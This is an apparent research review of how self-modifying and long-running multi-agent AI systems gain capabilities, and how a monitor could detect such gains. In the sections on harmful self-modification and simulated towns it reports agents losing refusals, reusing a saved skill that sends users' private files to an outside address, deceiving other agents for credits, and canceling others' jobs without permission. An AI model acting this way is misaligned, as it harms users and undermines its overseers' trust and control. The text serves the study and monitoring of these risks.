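With an empty memory, 49.8% of the model's moves were legal and 16.0% of those were good, so 8.0% of all its moves were good. With the memory that helped most, 83.5% were legal and 12.3% of those were good, which made 10.3% of all its moves good. The model had learned to stop playing on occupied points, but its legal moves were less likely to be good. None of the six memories raised the quality of legal moves on either set of positions.

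Reflexion might have lowered the average move quality by producing more legal moves in difficult positions. Ban and colleagues examined two of the memories using only positions where the model played legally both with and without them. The model still played good moves in 12 fewer positions with one memory and 19 fewer with the other.

The researchers don't count legal play as a capability because a legal move may do nothing to advance the game. This standard is probably too strict for monitoring agents. A system can reliably avoid occupied points or fail to do so, and an agent that stopped making invalid tool calls could become much more effective at tasks it already understood.

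### Twenty missed wins

Voyager's system had seven skills and a script the agent had written to combine them. The evolved skills gained good moves in 459 positions and lost them in 73. In full games, the system also learned to form an open four, which is a row of four stones with both ends empty. It did so in all 20 games, and the next move should have won each time.

The script lost all 20 games. In each game, both players could win in one move, but the script checked for the opponent's winning points first. It blocked one without checking for its own win, and the opponent won at the other. Blocking first works when only the opponent can win, but another skill, which created attacking positions, kept producing positions where both players could.

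When Ban and colleagues removed that attacking skill, the system won all 20 games. The removal revealed an ability that the skill had been suppressing, whereas the knockouts in the EQU experiments showed which parts an ability needed. Testing for gains as well as losses after a deletion could reveal abilities that a population would need only one small edit to use.

The 20 losses are weaker evidence than they appear, because the games followed only four different sequences of moves and the same fault caused every loss. They show how parts that are harmless alone can cause harm together, but not how often Voyager's skills would combine badly.

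### Later versions that added nothing

The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine used here rewrote a Gomoku strategy. These are the results for its main lineage. Version 4 was a side branch, and the score is the one the system used to guide evolution:

| Version | Wins in 20 games against the strongest opponent | Good moves in 1,756 positions | Score during evolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 20 | 48.7% | Not reported |
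| 1 | 0 | 78.6% | 150.4 |
| 2 | 15 | 70.7% | 275.2 |
| 3 | 19 | 70.5% | 347.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 64.6% | 357.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 63.0% | 312.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 63.0% | 312.6 |

Version 3 passed the checkpoint. Compared with the initial strategy, it gained good moves in 522 positions and lost them in 139, and it made the winning move in all 19 positions where it could win in one move. Versions 5 and 6 only lost good moves, in 103 and 29 positions respectively. Version 7 differed from version 6 in only one of 7,234 positions, where it gained a good move.

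The score rose between versions 3 and 5 even though wins fell from 19 to 9. It included one point for every move in the average game against the strongest opponent, so long games could offset lost wins. Eleven of version 5's 20 games reached the 200-move limit undecided.

Ban and colleagues are convincing about the later decline in capability, but less so about the earlier gain. The initial strategy already won every game, so version 3 could not improve on its record, and it won one game fewer. Version 1 had the best moves in individual positions but won no games. The position test therefore does not measure something that matters in a full game, so it is doubtful that version 3 was more capable than the initial strategy.

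In other systems, edits can also accumulate without adding much. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) measures how often agents restore lines of code they had deleted. About 30 percent of added lines exactly matched lines deleted earlier, so counting edits would overstate novelty.

### What one board game leaves open

Ban and colleagues give three counterexamples, and one is enough to show that the three usual signs don't guarantee a capability. But each design evolved only once, with one model and one game, so we can't tell from their results how often such failures occur or whether another run would fail in the same way. In Avida, populations that started out identical often turned out differently.

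The Gomoku versions also differ from the originals. In the original Reflexion, the agent's notes were about the task it was retrying, but here they had to help in any position. The original Voyager uses GPT-4 to write a program for each new task, while the Gomoku version played through a fixed script. The original Darwin Gödel Machine edits the agent that does the editing, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. Rewriting a Gomoku strategy doesn't make the agent better at further rewrites.

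Good moves are also unusually easy to identify in Gomoku. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to apply their framework to open-ended tasks, where rules often can't determine whether an action helps.

### Real gains in other games

Stronger models have shown larger gains. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let frozen models revise their own notes, strategies and Python tools between rounds of chess, Go and Hex. After each round, they tested the agents in games the agents couldn't learn from. In the harder chess setting, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 37.5 percent to an average of 73.3 percent over the last five of 21 checkpoints. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 25.0 to 66.4 percent, while several other models' scores barely changed.

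Each checkpoint had only 12 such games, so Fable 5's starting score could easily be off by about 14 points, but its gain is probably too large to be noise. In one run, Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine and repaired it after specific mistakes. For example, after throwing away winning positions, it changed how the engine handled repeated positions, which can lead to a draw.

These results are compatible with the Gomoku study. The chess agents used stronger models and could build a program that searched ahead, whereas the model using Reflexion's notes still had to pick each move itself. Game scores also can't show whether every revision helped or one useful tool made up for several bad revisions.

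Singh and colleagues measure how efficiently an agent learns, which they call plasticity:

plasticity = gain in score on held-out games ÷ cost of learning

Across the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained an estimated 298 points per $1,000 and Fable 5 only 57, although Fable 5 reached the highest level. An agent's current ability is therefore a poor predictor of how quickly it will improve. The ranking also depends on the task. In NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, Sol's average score fell while Claude Opus 5.5's roughly tripled.

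Some agents rarely used what they had saved. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna ignored its artifacts in about 98 percent of the decisions where one was relevant, compared with 2 to 6 percent for the four models that used theirs most. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) similarly distinguishes the ability to write useful updates from the ability to benefit from them. A weak agent could therefore accumulate material that becomes useful only when a stronger model takes over.

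Agents can also use their artifacts more often without performing better. In Go, the share of Claude Opus 4.8's decisions that used a relevant artifact without an identified mistake rose from about 60 to 93 percent, but its score on held-out games fell from 40 percent to between 10 and 25 percent.

The agents' gains are real, but they may not come from experience. Singh and colleagues didn't test whether the agents would have improved as much by spending the same computing power on their tools without feedback from games.

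### Gains that don't transfer

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested agents that traded in simulated markets. Their benchmark, EvoPathBench, gives an agent five chances to learn and freezes its artifacts before the first chance and after each of the five. The researchers compared the agent with one that never updates its artifacts, and also tested it with its own artifacts switched off.

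Seven of nine methods that carried information over from earlier tasks beat the non-learning agent in conditions similar to those they had learned from, but only four did so when conditions changed. The best method, SkillBoost, improved in both cases, and its advantage depended on its artifacts. SkillOpt improved only in familiar conditions, and switching off its artifacts made almost no difference overall.

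Lin and colleagues also tested whether agents kept an ability while learning something unrelated. The non-learning agent scored lower at the later check in 23.6 percent of cases, although it had no artifacts to damage. SkillOpt scored lower slightly less often, in 20.8 percent of cases, but its average drop was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the non-learning agent, a difference that can't be seen from how often each agent got worse.

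When the market's rules changed, no method reliably revised what it had learned. Longer skill files didn't reliably help either. Considering four possible updates instead of one produced better options, but the system often failed to choose them. A stricter rule for accepting updates cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, but it rejected an improvement in 16.5 percent of cases.

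The tests covered only five updates, so they can't show whether abilities build up over hundreds. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They conclude that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes become better at making them, but they find no evidence yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

In all of these experiments, people chose the task and measured progress on it. Fable 5's chess engine was an unplanned way to reach a goal that people had set, much as the populations that evolved EQU did so with different programs for a rewarded function. The experiments don't show whether the agents also gained abilities that nobody asked for.

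### Harmful changes during self-modification

Safety studies come closer to that question because they test for changes that the agents' tasks didn't call for. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it collected in memory. Before it had any memory, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With the strategies loaded, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

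This is probably a change in behavior rather than a new capability, since the model could presumably write such code all along. It still matters for monitoring, because refusals can hide an ability from testers. However, the comparison was with an empty memory, so it doesn't show whether these particular strategies caused the change or any coding advice in the prompt would have had a similar effect.

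Harmful changes can happen suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of a customer-service agent's work and tested its safety every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. In contrast, models that retrained themselves on their own data became less safe gradually.

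A workflow change that looked helpful also caused problems. An optimizer working on coding tasks produced a system that made three attempts and chose the best, much like one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, partly because the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, which were sometimes more dangerous.

Simple fixes only partly worked. Instructing the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still well below the original level. These were 2025 models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

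In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how harm from one task can carry over to later ones. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and the agent saves the procedure as a skill. When a later user asks only for the standard setup, the agent follows the saved skill and sends out that user's files too.

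The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, alternating malicious and harmless tasks. Then they cleared everything except the skill library and gave the agents only harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. The unsafe steps were often part of otherwise useful skills, so an agent that kept skills because they worked could also keep the unsafe steps.

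The experiment began with malicious requests, so it shows how agents inherit harmful procedures but not how such procedures arise spontaneously. All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. In tests on one of them, Mao and colleagues checked skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them, which reduced harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent. The agent also became less able to complete its harmless tasks in that session, because removing unsafe steps sometimes removed steps it needed.

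## What interacting AI agents have done when left running

Most of the agents in those experiments worked alone on tasks set by people. Researchers have also put agents together and left them running for days or weeks, sometimes with no task at all. The agents wrote laws, kept shared records, stole from one another and, in one case, sold a book. None of the long runs tested whether the agents could do anything at the end that they couldn't do at the start. Only TerraLingua had a control that could show whether sharing artifacts made a difference. Shorter experiments have compared groups with single agents, and the groups often did worse.

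### TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* places 20 agents on a 50 by 50 grid, where they use up energy at every step and regain it by finding food. Each agent lives for at most 100 steps, and a run lasts 3,000 steps unless the population dies out first. All the agents use the same language model, which never changes. They can rewrite a short memory at every step and create text artifacts that stay on the grid, where others can read, edit, carry away or destroy them. They can also reproduce, and their offspring inherit personality settings, such as openness and dominance, with random changes.

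The researchers ran each of eight conditions five times. In one of them, agents could write artifacts but never see them afterwards. These are the averages for that condition and the standard one:

| | Artifacts visible | Artifacts hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps until the run ended | 1,671 | 2,251 |
| Artifacts written per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Longest chain of artifacts building on earlier ones | 175 | 51 |
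| Complexity score of the texts | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The AI Anthropologist, the language model that analyzes each run afterwards, reconstructed the chains. For each artifact, it looked at what the agent could see and remember at the time of writing, and picked out earlier artifacts that the agent had probably drawn on. In one chain, agents kept extending a survival guide, and later versions combined advice from several notes. An agent acts once per step and lives for at most 100 steps, so a chain of 175 must have involved at least two agents, and probably many more.

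The method found chains of about 51 links even when no agent could read the artifacts. Some of those links may be real, because agents could remember their own notes and learn about other notes through messages. The much longer chains in the standard condition are still good evidence that agents built on one another's work, especially since the populations with hidden artifacts had more time to form chains. However, the experiment's design partly guarantees this difference, because agents can't extend notes they can't see.

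The notes may not have made agents more capable. Populations lasted longer when the artifacts were hidden, which the researchers think is because agents had less to process. The researchers report no direct test of whether the notes improved capability. Such a test would put new agents into identical worlds, give them either early or late notes from the same run, and compare how much food they found.

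Some of the activity came from the prompt, which in the standard condition told agents that they had no set goal but could explore, cooperate, compete or fight. When the researchers removed this passage, agents wrote fewer than half as many artifacts, though the longest chains still averaged 152. When the prompt encouraged creativity instead, agents wrote 9.6 artifacts each but neglected food and reproduction. These populations died out after 108 steps on average, so a high count of new artifacts did not indicate that a population would survive.

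The behaviors the AI Anthropologist labeled included division of labor, shared rules and occasional deception. One agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it wanted to keep others away. This behavior was new in that world, but a model trained on human writing could presumably mislead a rival from the start.

### Emergence AI's simulated towns

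*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that the startup Emergence AI ran for up to 15 days. Each began with ten agents and the same roles, rules and resources. In four towns, all the agents ran on a single language model, which differed from town to town, and in the fifth they ran on a mixture of the four. Agents kept memories and diaries, used more than 120 tools and voted on new rules. They could also write new tools, which became available to everyone if at least 70 percent of voters approved.

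| Town | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions | New tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | 12 | 1 |

Each row describes one run, which Akkil and colleagues chose as representative after running each town several times. They report that the repeats showed the same general pattern, though the numbers varied, and they make no causal claims about the models.

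Only two new tools appeared across the five towns, and new tools are the closest thing here to a measure of new capability. Agents used one six times and the other three times. Akkil and colleagues conclude that neither materially extended what the agents could do. The Claude town passed dozens of laws, but the researchers identified no new ability there.

New behavior was more common. On day 12, a Claude agent in the mixed town published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, cited four earlier papers by agents in the town, and made four predictions with probabilities. A language model could probably have written something similar on request, but this agent did it without being asked, which was new.

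A language model used as a classifier also overcounted bad behavior in the towns. It flagged 81 possible deceptions, which the researchers checked against the records of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed 39 and set aside 11 that were part of experiments the agents had declared. Fourteen were false alarms, including true reports of thefts and arson, and the researchers could not check the other 17. Counting offers would have been even more misleading. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two such deals across all the towns, and no completed bribes.

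The Claude town had no violence, theft or arson, yet it had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told others it had run out of credits and would shut down unless they sent some, although the records showed it still had credits. Someone monitoring only the use of forbidden tools would have missed all of these deceptions.

Akkil and colleagues argue that agents behave differently depending on which other agents are around them. Prohibited acts made up 4.6 percent of Grok agents' actions in a town of only Grok agents, but 0.4 percent in a town with a mix of models. The difference is large, but the lower figure comes from three agents in one run. Claude agents committed no violations in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town, which is too few to show that the other agents caused the change.

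The effect of time is also unclear. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers say agents turned to crime because they had ample time to evolve distinct traits. But Fortune (2026) reports that the Grok town had 183 crimes and died out within four days, so long exposure can't be the main explanation there. To separate the effect of time from that of the situation, researchers could put an agent with no memories into a town on day 12 and see whether it behaved like the agents that had been there from the start.

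### OpenLife and Moltbook

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) put six agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks. Every time an agent woke up, the software loaded files describing who it was and how it should act, and the agent could rewrite these files. Agents could also change how often they woke, and a background process wrote new skills for them or asked a human for help. Every call to the language model used some of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out was counted as dead.

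One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another, called sami, collected its essays into a book, and a stranger bought a copy for $5. The group also developed a way to vouch for one another's identity and a protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new computer once the others agreed that its old one had failed.

No agent earned enough to support itself, so Masumori and colleagues introduced an allowance of $15 a day. They observe that a model that is good at solving assigned problems is much worse at finding the problems it needs to solve to stay alive. They saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but they controlled the budgets and could stop any agent, so this is weak evidence of what less restricted agents would do.

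Masumori and colleagues had no control group and kept changing the system. They counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. The share of spontaneous messages rose steeply after late April, when the researchers also removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, stopped telling agents to stay silent when idle, and told them they were "artificial life, living in the real world." The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate emergence from the effects of these changes. Running a second group with the old instructions would have helped them do so.

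They also report that the agents became individuals, because each agent's solo writing became easier to tell apart from the others'. But the agents joined at different times, ran on several models and took up different projects. The measure compares the content of their writing, so it would rise if one agent wrote about music while another wrote about money. In conversation, the agents remained almost indistinguishable by this measure.

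Even a message that counts as spontaneous may have a human cause. The agent sami built a game largely because a stranger had asked for one in a forum comment. Another agent, liv, ran a command with a password-like key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it.

A striking post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could come from an agent acting on its own or from one whose owner told it what to write, and readers may not be able to tell which from the text alone. When software wakes agents on a schedule, as it does in OpenLife, repeated posts between scheduled times suggest that someone is prompting the agent. Posts that follow the schedule are weaker evidence that the agent is acting on its own, since its owner can write the instructions in advance.

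OpenLife's agents devised their own test for whether an agent was autonomous. It had to pass an authentication check without help, show a continuous record of running on its own budget, and collect signatures from established agents. These requirements would make impersonation harder, but a person could still tell a certified agent what to post. A complete log of everything the agent had read would be better evidence, and researchers could use it to rerun the agent without the human's messages and see whether it still did the same thing.

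### Teams compared with single agents

Controlled comparisons are easier when agents stop after finishing a definite job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The agents could write and change code in a shared workspace, and the researchers ran each setup about 30 times.

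One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the lowest possible average was

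(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams chose less safely than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was about 1 point lower. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Neither how a model behaved when acting alone nor how a team behaved on another task reliably predicted what the team would do.

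Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a harmful result if they found one. When the researchers controlled for these differences, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. This is only a correlation, but they also ran a more direct test by giving one programmer authority over the safety of the whole program. That usually helped, most reliably when that programmer also wrote a safety document for everyone. In the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained much less.

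These results describe the agents' behavior, because the safety score reflects which compromise they chose. The same models built safer programs when they worked alone.

Working together is harder for agents that serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator serving everyone. They tested five models in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each. In one set of scenarios, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible value there, compared with 64 percent for a coordinator. Larger teams were also less active. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of 16.

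GPT and Qwen agents canceled or cut back other agents' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so monitoring only the group's score would have made the interference look like an improvement.

A group's instructions can greatly affect its performance. In another set of scenarios, patients' agents had to arrange urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent, although the coordinator might also have improved with better instructions.

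The model was the same, so the teams had probably been capable of this all along. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a group lacks an ability, and agents that share notes might find equally useful instructions on their own. More communication doesn't always help, though. Without the extra instructions, Opus 5 teams at the clinic succeeded in 81.0 percent of cases when their agents couldn't message one another, compared with 69.5 percent when they could.

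### Can a group do what no member can?

Crediting a group with a new ability takes the same kind of baseline as crediting interaction in BFF: separate agents with as many attempts. Suppose one agent solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts. If nine agents work separately and someone can recognize a correct answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.87

A team of nine agents that solved the problem 80 percent of the time would look far more capable than one agent, but it would do worse than nine agents that never communicate.

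Large achievements by groups of agents are hard to interpret without comparing them to what separate agents with the same computing power can do. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents working together to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That result alone doesn't show whether separate agents would have failed. They also cite Xu et al. (2026), who found that a single agent often matches a team built from the same model.

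The evidence is better for groups whose members have different strengths. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed that a malicious user can combine individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that none of the models completes reliably alone. A person planned those combinations, but agents that can delegate work to one another might find similar ones without anyone planning them. None of the long-running experiments tested for this.

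Another way to look for coordination is to measure the mutual information between agents' choices, which is how much one agent's choice reveals about another's. Suppose two agents each pick one of two services, and both get served only if they pick differently. If each tosses a coin to choose, the mutual information is 0 bits. If each service is equally popular but the agents always pick different ones, it is 1 bit, because either choice reveals the other. It is also 1 bit if they always pick the same one, perhaps because both read the same message, even though they then always fail. High mutual information can therefore mean either successful coordination or a shared mistake.

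Measuring how much the agents' choices reveal about the result can also be misleading. In the coin-tossing case, knowing one agent's choice doesn't help predict whether the pair will succeed, but knowing both predicts it with certainty. Together the choices give 1 bit of information about the result that neither gives alone, which researchers call synergy. Yet the agents are choosing at random and succeed only half the time. Like a success rate, a synergy score needs to be compared with a baseline of agents that don't interact.

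*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) includes a baseline for how well agents can do without coordinating. Groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete at most eight of their requests. If all nine chose independently, using the same optimal probability, the services would complete 7.40 requests on average. A group that reliably did better would have to be coordinating or dividing up roles in some way. Instead, groups of all five models tested left capacity unused after learning that more was available.

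The researchers then gave every agent a number, with group members either all sharing one number or each getting a different one. Across all the groups, both arrangements used the same numbers and prompts. With two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both arrangements, but the groups' results were very different. Giving group members different numbers reduced the waste, probably because it made them less likely to crowd into the same service.

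In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led AI agents to keep avoiding a road even though it was less crowded. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average travel times under an hour, but none of the agents did. Groups of agents can therefore develop a harmful collective habit without any change in what each agent can do. People may avoid this problem more easily because they vary more.

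## Designing a monitor for a persistent agent population

A population of agents can change its behavior without gaining any new capability, so detecting new capability requires ruling out several other explanations. Researchers already have methods for most of this, which can be combined into a six-step monitor. AI developers already follow some of the steps. The rest are inferred from artificial life research, so it's uncertain how well they would work on AI agents.

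| Step | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Record the lineages of agents and artifacts | Routine in digital evolution; AI developers keep transcripts, which don't by themselves show descent |
| Save frozen systems | Routine in digital evolution and in some agent research |
| Run fixed and held-out tests | Established for AI models before release |
| Rerun with artifacts removed | In use in agent research; resembles a knockout test |
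| Compare with a control population | Mostly an inference from neutral shadows |
| Investigate what general measures flag | Developers scan transcripts for known problems; the general measures come from artificial life |

Most of the later steps depend on the first two. For example, nobody can rerun last month's agent with its notes removed unless someone saved both the agent and the notes.

### Recording lineages

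Whenever an agent writes, edits, copies or deletes an artifact, the software should record the time, the agent, the model version, the new text and whatever the agent had recently read. The reading history is needed because an agent can reword a neighbor's skill without copying a line, and a log of copied files would then show no connection between the two skills.

If the whole population runs on one server, a central log can record every parent and child. This is harder when agents run on many machines, because one lost record can cut a lineage in two. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) compares perfect tracking with hereditary stratigraphy, a method that Matthew Moreno, Emily Dolson and Charles Ofria introduced in 2022 for populations spread over many processors. Each digital organism carries a compact record of its own ancestry:

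1. At every birth, the software copies the parent's record to the offspring and adds a new random value, or fingerprint.
2. Two organisms have the same fingerprints for every generation before their lineages split, and mostly different ones afterwards.
3. Researchers compare the two records from the beginning. The first mismatch shows roughly when the lineages split.
4. Comparing records across the population lets them reconstruct its family tree.

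A one-byte fingerprint has 256 possible values, so two fingerprints match by chance once in 256 comparisons, which makes the split look slightly more recent than it was.

The record would grow forever if the software kept every fingerprint, so it deletes most of them. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (2024) gives an example with 4,096 time steps and 256 bits of storage, enough for 32 one-byte fingerprints. If the software spaces them evenly, it keeps one every 128 generations and can date any split to within about that interval.

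The monitor can also keep more of the recent fingerprints than the old ones, a policy that *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (2024) calls tilted. The gaps between fingerprints then grow in proportion to their age. With 32 fingerprints, researchers could date a split 10 generations ago to within about 3 generations, but one 4,000 generations ago only to within about 900. The tilted policy is better for tracing an ability that has just appeared, while even spacing is better for finding the old changes that made the ability possible.

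Reconstruction from a thinned record is approximate. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) therefore tested four resolutions, from 1 to 33 percent, to see how reconstruction errors affect statistics about the shape of the phylogenetic tree.

Living organisms also carry no record of lineages that died out. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* recommends saving "fossil" genomes during the run so that researchers can include those lineages. The equivalent for agents is to keep copies of deleted artifacts, which may have influenced other agents before their deletion.

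The software would probably need two changes to work for AI agents. It would have to store the fingerprints outside the artifacts, because an agent rewriting a file could easily delete them. It would also have to allow an artifact to have several parents. The lineages in the 2024 experiments were all asexual, but an agent may combine three old skill files into a new one, so the history of its artifacts is a network instead of a tree.

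Lineage records mainly require storage. They show where an artifact came from but not what it lets an agent do, and they may include files that an agent read but didn't use.

### Frozen systems and two sets of tests

A frozen system has to include the agent's instructions, tools, settings and exact model version as well as its artifacts. Lenski's laboratory can revive bacteria it froze decades ago, but operators who rent a model can't run a saved system again if the developer withdraws the model. They should therefore test each frozen system soon after saving it.

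Operators need both fixed and held-out tests. Fixed tests use the same tasks every time, which makes scores comparable over months. But persistent agents may save the answers, and operators may favor versions that happen to do well on these tests. Held-out tests use tasks that the agents have never seen and whose results never affect which versions survive. They take more work because someone has to keep writing new tasks of similar difficulty.

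Testing 200 abilities with 20 attempts each takes 4,000 attempts per frozen system. For a population of 20 agents, that is 80,000 attempts every time. Testing only a few agents from different branches of the lineage record would take fewer attempts, but it might miss an ability that only one agent has. Some tests should also use pairs or groups of agents.

Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If the true rate is 50 percent, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so only large gains would stand out. A set of 200 tests also can't detect an ability that none of them measures.

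### Removing artifacts

When a test shows a gain, the operators can rerun it with all the agent's artifacts removed. If the ability remains, it must come from the model, the instructions or the tools that people supplied. If it disappears, it depends at least partly on the artifacts, and the operators can look for the specific ones involved.

Suppose the agent has 300 skill files. Testing the ability 20 times with each file removed would take 6,000 attempts. It's faster to keep only half the files, test whether the ability survives, and repeat with the half that preserves it. Narrowing 300 files to one this way takes nine rounds, or between 180 and 360 attempts depending on how often the operators have to test both halves.

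Halving also handles duplicate files better than removing files one at a time, because it will still find one of two files that contain the same instructions. If neither half is enough to produce the ability, the ability depends on a combination of files from both halves, and the search will take longer.

Removing a file also shortens the model's input, which might affect its behavior regardless of the file's content. The operators should therefore repeat the test with an unrelated file of similar length in its place. They should also look for abilities that appear after a removal, as one did in Voyager's Gomoku games. These tests can't show how the same files would affect a stronger model.

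### Control populations

Removing an agent's artifacts shows that the agent depends on them, but not why the population accumulated them. The operators need to compare the population with others to learn why.

One option is to run a second population on the same tasks with the same model, but reset its artifacts to their original state at regular intervals. If only the main population gains an ability, its accumulated artifacts are probably responsible. If both gain it in the same week, the cause is probably something they share, such as a model update.

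Another kind of control changes artifacts at random. Each time an agent in the main population copies or deletes an artifact, the software does the same to a randomly chosen artifact in the control. Artifacts in the control therefore persist only by chance, as in a neutral shadow, so a skill that lasts much longer in the main population is probably useful.

Each control population costs about as much as the original. It's also hard to give the controls the same experiences when agents deal with the outside world. An operator can forward the controls a copy of a stranger's email, but if the original and a control write different replies, the stranger won't answer each as though it were the only one.

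A single control is also weak evidence, because identical populations often turn out differently. At EQU's success rate of 46 percent, the chance that exactly one of two populations would evolve it is

2 × 0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

Half of all pairs would differ even though the researchers had treated both populations the same way. Comparing three populations that kept their artifacts with three that did not would be more convincing. If three of the six gained the ability for reasons unrelated to their artifacts, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three had kept them.

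### How many runs to expect to need

Operators may want to know in advance whether a setup is likely to produce an ability. If the ability appears in a share p of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

runs = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

For p = 0.05, this gives −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, or 59 runs. The same calculation for some outcomes in digital evolution gives:

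| Outcome | Share of runs | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EQU with all nine functions rewarded | 46% | 5 |
| EQU with one or two simpler functions unrewarded | 34% | 8 |
| Learning in Ferguson and Ofria's experiment | 8% | 36 |
| Learning in Ferguson's harder version | 1.25% | 239 |
| Ferguson and Lalejini's number classification | 0.3% | 998 |

These figures assume that each run lasts as long as the original experiment and that a test would recognize the ability.

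If six AI agents each cost $15 a day, a 12-week run costs 6 × 15 × 84 = $7,560, and 59 runs cost about $446,000. Few operators would pay that to rule out an outcome with a 5 percent chance, but a smaller number of runs can still rule out higher rates. After 20 runs without the ability, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent, since a rate of 14 percent would still produce 20 clean runs about one time in 20.

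### Two false alarms a week

If each test has a 1 percent chance of showing a gain where there is none, testing 200 abilities every week produces an average of two false alarms a week, or about 104 a year. If the population gains one ability in that year, fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine. People who investigate that many false alarms may well stop taking alarms seriously.

Repeating each positive test with new tasks reduces false alarms. If the two tests are independent, the chance that an unchanged ability tests positive on both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which amounts to about one false alarm a year across all the abilities tested. But if each test detects a real gain 80 percent of the time, the pair detects it 64 percent of the time. Abilities are tested every week, so the chance of missing a lasting gain three weeks in a row is 0.36³, or about 5 percent.

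Retesting helps only when the first alarm was due to chance. If the operators changed how they score answers, for example, the second test will probably produce the same false alarm.

### Tests that allow repeated checking

A monitor that never stops also accumulates false alarms. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a weekly test of a single ability has a 41 percent chance of raising at least one in a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any test designed for a fixed number of observations will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it.

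*Who Drifted* (2026) studies systems in which a language model judges another system's output. It tests a standard statistical check repeated after every observation, which raised a false alarm in 75 percent of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 percent from the other. Some of the check's apparent detections also came before the change had happened.

Sequential tests avoid this by controlling the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the definition:

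probability that an unchanged system ever triggers an alarm ≤ α

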